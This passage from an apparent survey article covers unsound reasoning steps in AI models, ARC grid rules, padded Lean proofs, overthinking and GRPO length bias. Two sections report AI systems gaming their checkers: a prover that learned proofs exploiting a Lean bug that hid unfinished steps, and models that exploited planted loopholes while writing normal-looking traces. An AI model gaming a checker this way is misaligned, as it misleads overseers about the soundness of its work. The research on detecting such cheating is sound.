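| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 13 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning | 114 | 5 | 26 |
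| DeepSeek V3 | 79 | 3 | 22 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 172 | 2 | 17 |
| Qwen 72B | 51 | 10 | 22 |
| QwQ 32B | 115 | 1 | 19 |

The newer judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was apparently used without the manual review, so some of its flags are probably false alarms. The two judges agreed on 98% of steps, but this is weak evidence for the robustness Arcuschin and colleagues claim, because nearly all steps are clean and easy to agree on. Both columns support the finding that reasoning models take fewer unsound steps than ordinary ones. For Qwen, the difference is larger than the paper reports. The paper's 8.7% rate for Qwen 72B seems to come from dividing that model's ten cases by QwQ's 115 correct answers, and the correct rate would be at least 20%.

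Models can often recognise these errors afterwards. In a fresh conversation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 17 of its 21 confirmed bad steps to be clearly illogical, compared with 88 of about 1,240 other steps. This doesn't prove that it noticed the errors while writing. Arcuschin and colleagues take such steps as a sign that the written reasoning didn't produce the answer. The model may have remembered the answer, or it may have guessed that one failed example was typical. If it guessed, the trace records its poor reasoning fairly accurately, except for the claim of a careful examination.

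A correct answer is still some evidence of sound reasoning. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet try the 13 problems again, twice each. Of the 26 new solutions, 17 contained an unsound shortcut, and only five of those reached the correct answer, compared with eight of the nine solutions without an unsound shortcut.

Stricter graders find far more flawed reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an expert review of olympiad solutions in which only 12.5% of o1's correct final answers had fully correct reasoning. None of DeepSeek R1's did, although R1 had just two confirmed cases among the Putnam solutions. The reviewers wanted complete proofs, whereas the Putnam study counted only blatant leaps. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored three small models automatically and rated the reasoning behind 50%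 to 69% of their correct answers as flawed. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing the grading standard, and only a checker that requires every step, as the proof language Lean does, removes the grader's discretion.

### Rules for coloured grids

The intended method is easier to identify in grid puzzles, because their designers write down a rule for each one. The best-known collection is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Scoring depends only on the final grid.

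ConceptARC is a simpler set of grid puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as inside and outside. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models 480 test grids and asked them to state their rule for each one as well as draw the output grid. Team members then sorted the rules into those that matched the intended one, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that didn't fit.

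Models usually receive the grids as numbers, with one digit for each colour. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead listed the rarest numbers in order and took the second smallest. Here is a simplified version with invented grids:

| Grid | Middle position | Second smallest number |
|---|---|---|
| 3 5 8 (example) | 5 | 5 |
| 2 4 7 (example) | 4 | 4 |
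| 1 6 9 (test) | 6 | 6 |
| 9 1 6 (test) | 1 | 6 |

Claude's rule happened to give the correct colour on the test grid. Other unintended rules treated the sparsest colour as the bottom shape in a stack, or described the examples case by case in words.

These are the results for grids given as numbers, with the models allowed to run Python. People saw the grids as pictures.

| | Correct grids (%) | Correct grids with the intended rule (%) | With another rule that fits (%) | With a rule that doesn't fit (%) |
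|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| People | 73.0 | 91.1 | 3.9 | 5.0 |

About 27% of o3's correct grids therefore came with an unintended or wrong rule. Beger and colleagues put the human figure at about 7%, but their total includes unclear or missing rules. Excluding these, as the table does, gives 9%. The gap is still wide, though people never saw any numbers, so they couldn't have used the order of the colour codes.

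Many of the unintended rules failed on the test grids. Based on the published percentages, o3 drew the correct grid about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule and about 55% of the time when it stated another rule that fitted the examples. A single correct grid is decent evidence that the model found the intended rule, but far from conclusive.

The ratings look fairly sound. Four raters working independently on 192 rules agreed 85% of the time on average, and the stated rule matched the model's own grid in over 90% of cases. A match doesn't prove that the model used the rule, since an explanation can fit an answer without describing how the model got it, as Claude's account of how it adds numbers does. When the researchers ran 48 of the test grids three times, a model's rule got the same rating all three times in only about 55% of cases.

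When the models were given pictures instead of numbers, grid accuracy had the opposite problem and understated how often they found the intended rule. For example, o3 drew only 29% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40%.

When Beger and colleagues also replaced the ten digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "?", GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from about 79% to 65%. The puzzles are logically identical, so the model evidently relied on the digits in some way. It may have used their order, or it may handle grids better in the format it has seen most often.

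### More grids and more uses of a rule

Two follow-ups from 2026 test the rules more strictly. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, so that a rule based on accidental features has more chances to fail. The best of the open models they tested got 63% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Some of these failures must come from mistakes in drawing the grids rather than from wrong rules. A model that uses the intended rule and draws each grid correctly 90% of the time would complete all ten only 35% of the time, so the result doesn't show how often the rule was wrong.

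Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave five leading models five extra tasks using the rule of each ARC puzzle: write it as a program, sort valid pairs of grids from invalid ones, make up a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. The models drew 63% to 89% of the ordinary test grids correctly but passed all five extra tasks on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. On 50 newly written puzzles, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

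Here too, much of the drop comes from asking more questions, though varying them has a small effect. The researchers checked this with GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had once passed every test. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tests and in 20.2% with the same test repeated five times.

They also report that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model's program was right but its answer to another test was wrong, the program's output matched that answer only 21% of the time. A low figure is nearly guaranteed, because a correct program's output won't match almost any wrong answer. The result does show that the model's mistakes weren't due to misunderstanding the rule, at least in the conversation where it wrote the program. Each test took place in a separate conversation, so the model may have inferred a different rule in another one.

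A few example grids usually fit more than one rule, and Beger, Yi and Mitchell acknowledge that a pair they label invalid may follow another rule that fits the examples. On the new puzzles, the models accepted 47% to 71% of the wrong outputs that people had produced. Some of those people probably read the examples in a different but sensible way, so a model that accepts their output has missed the designer's rule but has not necessarily reasoned badly.

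## Machine-written Lean proofs that are correct but long

The proof language Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from a small set of logical rules, so checking a proof doesn't depend on a grader's judgement. Models often write very long Lean proofs, but the length is no reason to doubt the theorem. A proof about all whole numbers has to cover every one of them, whereas long logical formulas usually failed on new worlds because they only had to fit the worlds shown.

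### What Lean checks

Here are two proofs that if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1. They adapt an example from *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026).

```
theorem direct (a b c : Nat) (hab : a ≤ b) (hbc : b ≤ c) : a ≤ c + 1 :=
  Nat.le_succ_of_le (Nat.le_trans hab hbc)

theorem padded (a b c : Nat) (hab : a ≤ b) (hbc : b ≤ c) : a ≤ c + 1 := by
  have h1 : a ≤ b := hab
  have h2 : b = b := rfl
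  have h3 : a ≤ c := Nat.le_trans h1 hbc
  have h4 : a ≤ c := h3
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le h4
```

The direct proof combines two facts from Lean's library. The first, "le_trans", gives a ≤ c, and the second, "le_succ_of_le", gives a ≤ c + 1. In the padded proof, each "have" line adds an intermediate claim and its proof. The claim h1 repeats an assumption, h2 is the claim that b equals itself, and h4 repeats h3. Both proofs are correct and prove the same theorem.

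*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), a paper about a proof-writing model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, includes proofs with similar padding. In the model's proof that cos(π/7) − cos(2π/7) + cos(3π/7) = 1/2, four of the intermediate claims only equate a cosine with itself. Another proof, of an olympiad problem about three whole numbers, states one equation four times within 14 intermediate claims. One reader in Jiang's online discussion *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025) marvelled at a Lean proof that ran from page 23 to page 32 of the paper.

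People and models usually write Lean proofs with tactics, commands that fill in steps automatically. The tactic omega, for example, proves many statements about whole-number arithmetic. Lean turns these commands into a proof term, a single expression that spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that term against the logical rules. A faulty tactic shouldn't be able to get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel would reject the proof term.

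### Training a model to shorten proofs

Many models learn to write Lean proofs through reinforcement learning, with Lean as the checker. Correct proofs earn the same reward whatever their length, so nothing in this training discourages padding. Seed-Prover's proof for the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is 4,357 lines long and has 16 times as many characters as the informal solution.

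Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to shorten such proofs. They had no pairs of long and short proofs to learn from, so they generated their own material. They broke up longer proofs into 518,000 small theorems, filtered out the trivial ones, and had an existing prover write proofs for 145,000 of the rest. They then repeated three steps:

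1. The model suggests four shorter versions of each proof.
2. Lean checks the suggestions, and the shortest correct version replaces the proof.
3. The model trains on the pairs in which the new proof is at least 20% shorter.

They also trained a version by reinforcement learning. A correct proof earned a reward equal to the fraction by which it was shorter than the original, and an incorrect or longer one earned nothing. (The formula in the paper has the sign reversed, presumably by mistake.) This version did better with a single attempt, but the other version did slightly better on the best of 32 attempts.

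A simple program first shortens a finished proof by deleting tactics that do nothing. The model then generates many shorter versions, Lean checks them all, and the shortest correct one becomes the starting point for the next round. If every version fails, the old proof stays. Gu and colleagues generated 64 versions in each of six rounds and 1,024 in each of two more, with more sampling for the olympiad proofs.

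Lean has to check the model's suggestions because they are often wrong. In one experiment, Lean accepted 63% of them for miniF2F, a collection of mostly school-level competition problems, but only 27% for PutnamBench, which uses Putnam competition problems. An unreliable model is still safe to use here, since its mistakes waste only computing time.

These are the results, with length in Lean tokens. The last column follows from the published lengths.

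| Proofs | Number | Average length before | Average length after | Average cut per proof (%) | Cut in total length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 194 | 334 | 75 | 87 | 78 |
| PutnamBench | 75 | 1,468 | 811 | 57 | 45 |
| Seed-Prover's 2025 olympiad proofs | 4 | 22,665 | 11,737 | 49 | 48 |

The average cut per proof gives a proof of 50 tokens as much weight as one of 5,000, and the long proofs were harder to shorten. Total length therefore fell by a smaller percentage than the average cut, particularly on PutnamBench. The results are still good evidence that much of the original length was unnecessary. One Putnam proof shrank from 1,097 tokens to 76. Even shorter proofs could exist, because the method stops when the model runs out of attempts, not when it reaches the shortest possible proof.

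Shortening a proof usually made it run faster too. Of the 269 proofs from miniF2F and PutnamBench, 164 sped up by more than 10%, and 78 of those by more than 50%. But some became much slower, typically because the model had replaced an efficient argument with a short command that tries every case. When Gu and colleagues selected for less computation instead of fewer tokens, these large slowdowns disappeared on miniF2F. The number of proofs that sped up by more than 10% rose from 114 to 138 out of 194, and the proofs were only slightly longer.

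### Intermediate claims in OpenAI's library

The text of a proof can be a poor guide to the size of its proof term, since a single word such as "omega" can generate hundreds of steps. Aryal therefore measured the proof terms. The study compared a random 96 of the 524 projects in OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with mathlib, Lean's main library, which hundreds of people have written and reviewed. The comparison left out proofs with fewer than ten steps and covered about 26,000 proofs from OpenAI and 143,000 from mathlib.

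A proof term is a tree, and its size, like a formula's, is the number of nodes. An intermediate claim can make it smaller if the proof uses the claim repeatedly. Suppose that deriving a claim takes 10 nodes and the proof needs it three times. Writing out the derivation each time takes 30 nodes. Naming the claim takes 14, which is 10 for the derivation, one for introducing the name and three for using it. In general, naming a claim with a derivation of size s and u uses saves space when

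(u − 1) × s > u + 1

A claim used only once, such as h3 in the padded proof, never saves space, because the left side is zero.

In extreme cases, intermediate claims can make a proof enormously shorter. In 1984, the philosopher George Boolos described an inference that can be proved in a few pages with intermediate claims, but whose proof without them would be too long to write down in the physical universe. The reductions in these libraries are far smaller.

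Aryal calculated the size of each proof with and without its intermediate claims. The table also includes two smaller AI-written collections and some human research projects, which, like OpenAI's, aim at particular results. The last two columns show the share of the available compression that the proofs achieved.

| Collection | Proofs with intermediate claims (%) | Proofs larger with them than without (%) | Compression realised, all proofs (%) | Compression realised, no automation (%) |
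|---|---|---|---|---|
| mathlib | 17 | 13 | 73 | 86 |
| Human research projects | 33 | 26 | 61 | 82 |
| OpenAI | 47 | 40 | 31 | 55 |
| Sphere packing, by Gauss | 54 | 50 | 14 | 33 |
| Putnam 2025, by AxiomProver | 73 | 67 | 30 | – |

Most of the gap between 40% and 13% arises because OpenAI's proofs have intermediate claims nearly three times as often as mathlib's. Among the proofs that have any, about 85% of OpenAI's and about 76% of mathlib's are larger with their claims than without them. The gap is therefore not good evidence that OpenAI's model chooses its claims much less carefully than people do.

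The waste is also small. OpenAI's proofs were on average about 5% larger than they would have been with only the claims that save space, compared with 1% for mathlib. A claim that saves no space may still help a reader see what the next few lines are for. In mathlib, 74% of intermediate claims are used only once.

### Repetition and automation

A proof can also be too long because it repeats a derivation instead of naming it. To measure this, Aryal removed all the intermediate claims and calculated how small each proof would become if every repeated piece were named wherever that saved space. Savings are measured in bits, and each bit halves the proof's size. For example, if a proof has 400 nodes without any claims and 100 with the best naming, the available saving is two bits. If the useful claims in the original proof reduce it to 200 nodes, they save one bit, or half of the available compression.

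Over all proofs, OpenAI's library achieved 31% of the available compression and mathlib 73%. Mathlib also did better among proofs of similar size, except very small ones, so proof size doesn't explain the gap. But only 1.1% of OpenAI's proofs missed a saving of one bit or more, compared with 0.1% of mathlib's.

Mathlib also has some extreme cases. One proof, that a particular matrix has determinant 1, has 561,653 nodes because a tactic generated the same pieces over and over. Naming those pieces would reduce it to 21,052 nodes.

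Automation affects the comparison because tactics such as omega write a certificate, a detailed justification of their answer, into the proof term. Certificates make up 32% of the steps in OpenAI's proof terms and 9% in mathlib's. They are often repetitive, and an author can't name a piece inside one. Without the proofs that call automation, the share of compression realised rises to 55% for OpenAI and 86% for mathlib, so automation accounts for only part of the gap.

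Aryal also concludes that OpenAI's proofs are longer mostly because they call more automation. The median project has 27 steps per theorem in OpenAI's library and 18.5 in mathlib. The published figures support the automation explanation less clearly than Aryal's wording suggests. A random OpenAI project has longer proofs than a random mathlib project 87% of the time, or 73% when proofs that call automation are left out (50% would mean no difference). Some extra length evidently remains, but these percentages don't show how many steps automation added. The needless intermediate claims are just as common without automation.

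Human research projects have a median of 29 steps per theorem, slightly more than OpenAI's. Mathlib's proofs are probably shorter partly because reviewers shorten and rewrite them before accepting them. But the research projects still have fewer needless claims than OpenAI's and achieve more of the available compression. This comparison is rather uncertain because it includes only 11 projects from two efforts.

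The measurements look sound. Aryal had an AI coding agent write the analysis programs, then tested their output against mathematical theorems it had to satisfy. One of these tests failed for more than half of the mathlib proofs it applied to, which exposed two programming errors. After further corrections, it held for every proof. The compression measure misses some possible reductions in size because it counts only identical pieces as repetition, whereas a mathematician's lemma is often a general statement that the proof applies to several different objects.

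### The wrong statement or an extra assumption

This padding does not make the theorems less certain. A reader who only wants to know whether a theorem holds can skip the proof and read the formal statement and its definitions. Errors in the statement or definitions are more serious than padding, because Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant.

Subtraction is a common source of mistakes. Lean's natural numbers start at zero, and it defines 2 − 3 as 0. The statement a − b + b = a looks obvious but is therefore false for a = 2 and b = 3, since the left side gives 3. A statement can also be vacuous, meaning its assumptions contradict each other. If a problem requires x to be both less than 3 and greater than 5, any conclusion follows, and a model can pass with a valid proof that takes a shortcut, deriving the contradiction instead of solving the intended problem.

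Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, reported false and vacuous statements in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek released with its model. He wrote that every new benchmark has such errors. Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, automatically compared the formal and informal statements in miniF2F and flagged 15.2% of the test items as mismatched. Experts checking by hand had found a similar rate, but the two methods may have flagged different problems.

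The same difficulty arises with research results. In October 2026, Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen argued that parts of OpenAI's written proof on the Navier–Stokes problem don't match their Lean versions. According to Aryal, in one of their examples an estimate needs four additional derivatives in the paper and five in the formal result. They said that Lean checks the formal statement, and someone still has to compare that statement with the paper. They did not say that the written proof is wrong.

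Added assumptions are easier to detect. Lean lets users assume a statement as an axiom or leave a gap with the word "sorry", but it also has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary proofs need at most three standard axioms. Yang and colleagues inspected 635 proofs of miniF2F problems from two provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, and found no gaps. Eleven of the Kimina proofs used a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the result, so checking them requires trusting Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. The published "proofs" from a third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, were only the problem statements with "sorry" in place of the proofs.

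### A short proof that never reached the kernel

Bugs in Lean itself are another risk, and DeepSeek's model found one. As first published, *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* reports that the large model solved 49 problems in PutnamBench and that a much smaller version solved 13 others. The paper presents the 13 extra solutions as the result of a skill the small model discovered during reinforcement learning, which involved using cardinals, the numbers that measure the sizes of sets.

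One of the proofs in the paper's appendix shows what the technique did. The problem concerns a square grid with n rows and n columns in which every entry is 1 or −1. Any two rows are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products gives zero. If some a rows and b columns meet only in 1s, the task is to prove that a × b ≤ n. The heart of the model's proof has three steps:

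1. a × b equals itself after a conversion to a cardinal and back.
2. This is at most n after the same conversion, by the tactic "apply?".
3. That equals n.

The second step is the whole problem. The tactic "apply?" searches the library for a fact that finishes a step, and if it finds none, it suggests partial matches and leaves a "sorry". The proof also never uses the condition that the rows are orthogonal, and the claim is false without it. For example, in a two-by-two grid of 1s, a × b can be 4 while n is 2.

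Lean should have reported the gap. But Rute explains that in version 4.9.0, which DeepSeek used, the conversion combined with "apply?" triggered a bug in the part of Lean that processes the text. Lean didn't report the "sorry", didn't record the theorem, and never sent the proof to the kernel. InfoQ (2025) also quotes Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, warning that the Putnam proofs might contain a hidden "sorry".

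The paper's appendix therefore supports the report that the model benefited from a bug, but the size of the benefit is less clear. When Rute wrote, people had confirmed three affected proofs, two of them among the small model's Putnam solutions, but the paper describes the technique as frequent in that model's output. The технique was noticeably absent from the large model's proofs, so the bug probably explains little of its score of 49. For miniF2F, Rute expected the correction to remove only one solution. The original paper reports 439 solved problems across the miniF2F test and validation sets. Yang and colleagues audited 438 from DeepSeek and found them all sound, so DeepSeek may have withdrawn the faulty one.

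This is the same failure as in the train puzzles, where training rewarded whatever the checker accepted. Here the checker accepted a few false proofs, and the model apparently learned to write more like them. Their length would not have helped anyone detect them, since the false proof of the grid problem takes about ten lines.

Newer versions of Lean no longer have this bug, and an existing check would have caught it at the time. Asking Lean to list the axioms behind the theorem produces an error, because Lean never recorded the theorem. One participant in the discussion Rute started warned that the next bug might get past this check, and advised laboratories to use the safest available checking during training, even if it is slower.

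### What long proofs cost

Long proofs are mainly a problem for the people who work with them. A proof can explain why a theorem is true and suggest how to prove related ones, but few readers will find the main idea in 4,357 lines. Gu and colleagues give this difficulty as one reason for shortening proofs, and another is that long proofs are slow to compile.

Gu and colleagues also suspected that models learn less from convoluted proofs, and tested this by training a model on either the original or the shortened proofs of the same problems. The model trained on the shortened proofs scored about 2% better on miniF2F. They call these experiments preliminary, and the difference is small.

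Compiling can become a serious obstacle at the scale of OpenAI's library, which has 26 million lines. Aryal could not compile all of it on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, so the study covers only 96 projects. Aryal excluded one further project because it stalled for more than 45 minutes.

Long proofs can also be harder to maintain. Lean and mathlib change constantly, and a proof stops compiling if it refers to a fact that now has a different name or form. When Aryal moved all the collections to one recent version, 20% of the theorems in the AI-written sphere-packing project failed, as did 11% of those in the Putnam solutions and 67% of those in a small set of olympiad solutions. In a human-written project on Fourier series, about 5% failed. The collections started from different versions, so these rates don't isolate the effect of length, but Aryal found that longer proofs were more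 likely to break. A theorem remains true when its proof stops compiling, but someone has to repair the proof before others can build on it in the new version.

Shortening a proof doesn't always make it easier to follow. Replacing ten readable steps with one call to `omega` saves tokens, but the reader learns less about why the theorem holds. Gu and colleagues measured length and computing time, but nobody has yet tested whether mathematicians find the shortened proofs easier to follow.

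## Long reasoning on easy problems

Models often write long reasoning traces for questions that need almost no reasoning. These traces come before the answer, whereas a padded Lean proof is part of the answer, where anyone can inspect or shorten it. Overthinking wastes time and money, and it lowers accuracy when a model reaches the right answer and then abandons it. Researchers measure how often this happens by cutting traces short and making the model answer from what it has written so far.

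### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early description of the problem in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. They asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, for the sum of 2 and 3. It wrote 13 solutions in 901 tokens, although the first, 39 tokens long, was already right. In later solutions, it counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction, and converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals.

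Chen and colleagues counted any stretch of text that states an answer as a solution, and used a language model to find the boundaries. A second language model sorted the 13 solutions into seven methods, so almost half of them repeated an earlier method. They measured efficiency by dividing the number of tokens up to the first correct answer by the total, which gives 39 / 901, or 4.3%.

They then tested two reasoning models and two ordinary ones on maths problems. These are the results for the easiest and hardest sets:

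| Model | Reasoning model? | Elementary word problems, correct (%) | Tokens | Competition problems, correct (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | no | 95.6 | 166 | 75.4 | 553 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | no | 96.3 | 213 | 86.8 | 593 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | yes | 96.9 | 742 | 93.0 | 2,408 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 97.1 | 845 | 96.4 | 2,704 |

On the elementary problems, the reasoning models wrote about four times as much as the models they were compared with and scored about a point higher. On the competition problems, they wrote more by a similar factor and scored 6 to 21 points higher, though the models differ in more than the length of their traces. When a reasoning model's response contained the right answer, its first solution was right in over 92% of cases.

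The efficiency measure counts every check after a right answer as waste. But only someone with the reference answer can tell that the answer was already right, and sometimes a later solution corrected a wrong first one. Chen and colleagues also trained QwQ to prefer shorter versions of its own traces. When those versions ended after the second correct solution, its responses to competition problems shrank to 1,331 tokens and accuracy hardly changed, at 92.8%. When they ended after the first, responses shrank to 1,016 tokens and accuracy fell to 91.0%, a loss of ten problems out of 500. One check therefore seems worth keeping, although the ten-problem difference could be partly chance.

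### The same model with thinking on and off

Qwen3 models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, which allows a cleaner comparison because the model stays the same. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, tested 14 models on six sets of mostly simple questions and found that thinking made responses five to twenty times slower. One set asks about dates, such as what the date will be 1,000 days from now, and its higher levels require counting days across many leap years. These are some of the results for the largest model, Qwen3-235B.

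| Questions | Correct, thinking off (%) | Correct, thinking on (%) | Words, off | Words, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems, grade 1 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 47 | 320 |
| Word problems, grade 5 | 76.0 | 90.4 | 127 | 702 |
| GSM8K | 74.8 | 91.5 | 118 | 1,022 |
| Dates, level 1 | 95.9 | 99.4 | 71 | 261 |
| Dates, level 3 | 32.2 | 52.5 | 309 | 2,486 |
| Dates, level 5 | 8.7 | 45.4 | 324 | 3,336 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that thinking is valuable only in a "narrow middle ground", because it is wasted on easy questions and has no benefit on questions beyond the model's capacity. Their figures for the easiest questions fit this, but thinking helped most on the hardest dates, where accuracy rose from 9% to 45%. It helped there even though the model had reached some kind of limit and still failed more than half of the questions.

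They also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to split the traces of four models into pieces that each propose an answer, and to label each piece as a check, a correction, a return to an earlier approach or a new approach. Three of the models tended to reach the right answer late and then check it repeatedly. Qwen3-235B switched between several candidate answers, and could reach the right one at any stage and then abandon it.

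On the level 3 dates, stopping after two checks in a row cut the text by about half for both models, but Qwen3-235B improved from 52.9% to 62.2% while Qwen3-32B fell from 83.8% to 68.9%. Stopping Qwen3-32B after three checks instead raised its score to 80.2%, with 40% less text than usual. A check that looks redundant can therefore matter a good deal, and a stopping rule that works for one model may not work for another.

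### Cutting a trace at every step

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measured how often further reasoning loses a correct answer:

1. The model answers a question normally, and a program splits its trace into steps at the line breaks.
2. The program cuts the trace after each step, and also before the first one. At each cut it adds "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and makes the model answer.
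3. It compares each of these answers with the reference answer.

Suppose the right answer is 15 and a model's successive answers as it reasons are 12, 15, 15, 18 and 18. The model reaches the right answer on its second attempt but changes to a wrong one on its fourth. Caldarella and colleagues call this harmful overthinking. If the model had stayed at 15, the extra steps would have been merely verbose.

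They tested two language models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. In percent of questions:

| Model and test | Right without reasoning | Right at the end | Right at some cut | Right at some cut, wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3, AIME | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 33.3 |
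| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 | 20.3 |
| InternS1, AIME | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 33.3 |

Qwen3's reasoning traces on AIME averaged 373 steps, although it needed only 30 on average to first reach the right answer. Models lost correct answers less often on easier material. Five models that can read images did so on 4% to 8% of the diagram questions in AI2D.

The column "right at some cut" counts a question as solved if any of the model's many attempts is correct. GPQA questions have four options, so a model guessing independently at five cuts would be right at least once with probability 1 − 0.75^5, or 76%. Caldarella and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could stop at the right place without knowing the answer. They argue against luck as the explanation because models lost correct answers more often on open questions (24% of those solved at some point) than on multiple-choice ones (11%),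 where guessing works better. This argument is reasonable, but the open questions may have been harder and had longer traces.

Blind guessing can't explain the AIME results, since the answers range from 0 to 999. But a model may write down the right number as one of several candidates without a good reason to prefer it. The AIME percentages are also based on few problems. Most of the percentages don't correspond to a whole number of the competition's 30 problems, so they may come from a subset or from repeated runs.

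Stopping the image-reading models once their answer had stayed the same for five steps, a rule that doesn't use the reference answer, shortened traces from 17.2 steps to 8.9 but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Caldarella and colleagues also report that harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%, which doesn't fit their definition of it. The full traces were right at some cut on 76.6% of questions (66.5% + 10.1%). Shortened versions of them can't exceed that share, but the reported figures add up to 82.7% (64.3% + 18.4%).

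*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (October 2026) gives a broader estimate, also made with hindsight. Across six models, an average of 64% of thinking tokens came after accuracy had peaked. Final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 points below the peak, depending on the model. Most steps late in a trace left accuracy unchanged, so they were more often unnecessary than harmful.

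### A formula that spares long wrong answers

One proposed cause of long traces is a division in GRPO, the training method that compares several answers to the same question. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, analysed how strongly GRPO pushes each token of an answer up or down:

weight per token = (reward − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards × number of tokens in the answer)

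Suppose a model writes four answers to a question, two right and two wrong. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

| Answer | Reward | Reward compared with the group | Tokens | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 1 | +1 | 100 | +0.01 |
| Right, long | 1 | +1 | 1,000 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, short | 0 | −1 | 100 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, long | 0 | −1 | 1,000 | −0.001 |

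A wrong answer ten times as long as another wrong answer gets the same total penalty, spread over ten times as many tokens. If the two are identical up to the point where the short answer stops and the long one continues with "Wait", training pushes down the probability of stopping ten times as hard as the probability of continuing. If the two choices were about equally likely before, the model will now continue more often, even though continuing didn't help. For right answers the effect is reversed, and training favours the short one.

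Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO, replaces the number of tokens with a constant and drops the standard deviation. With a constant of 1,000, every token in either wrong answer has a weight of −0.5 / 1,000 = −0.0005.

They compared the two methods by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, on competition maths. Under GRPO, responses kept growing after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter on the test questions, with similar accuracy. This is good evidence that the formula contributed, although Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once, and the other division changes how much hard questions count in training. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides further evidence that wrong answers play a role, since a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer responses than one trained only on right ones.

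The division explains long wrong answers better than long correct ones. It favours shorter correct answers, so on its own it should have made 13 correct solutions to 2 + 3 less likely. Models may check their work on easy questions because checking earned rewards on hard ones, but these experiments didn't test that.

Liu and colleagues also found the same division outside GRPO, in five public implementations of PPO, an older training method whose published formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every text has the same length, so the division is harmless.

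Later methods changed the division, but they didn't make training entirely neutral on length. According to *ERPO* (2026), DAPO averages over all the tokens in use instead of over each answer separately. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) notes that this gives wrong answers more influence than right ones if wrong answers are longer on average. Dr. GRPO makes training updates noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026).

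GSPO, another successor, kept the division by each answer's length. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained the same image-reading model with both methods on the same data, and responses grew longer under GRPO but shorter under GSPO. They attribute the difference to GSPO discarding more wrong answers than right ones during training, which leaves mainly the preference for short right answers. They consider the length bias minor in ordinary GRPO because the preferences for short right answers and long wrong ones roughly balance. When they cancelled the division in GSPO, responses became longer, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by up to 6.9 points.

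Removing the division shortened responses in one study and lengthened them in another. The training questions also affect length, because GSPO's responses grew when the researchers added harder maths problems. The developers of the leading commercial models don't publish their exact training formulas, so outsiders can't tell how much this bias affects those models' traces.

### Early answers as a sign of cheating

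The cutting technique can also detect shortcuts. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang and colleagues planted loopholes in training tasks, such as a "problem ID" that was actually the answer, or a checker that accepted any negative number. Models learned to use these loopholes while writing normal-looking traces. Trace length didn't reveal the cheating, since it changed in much the same way for models that didn't cheat.

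Wang and colleagues cut each trace at several points, sampled answers there, and plotted the average reward against the share of the trace used. The score is the area under the curve. Suppose an honest model earns the reward 0% of the time with none or a quarter of its trace, 20% with half, 60% with three quarters, and 100% with all of it. Joining these points with straight lines gives a score of 0.325. A model that copies the problem ID earns the reward at every cut and scores 1, but an honest model asked for 2 + 3 also scores 1 because it can answer without the trace.

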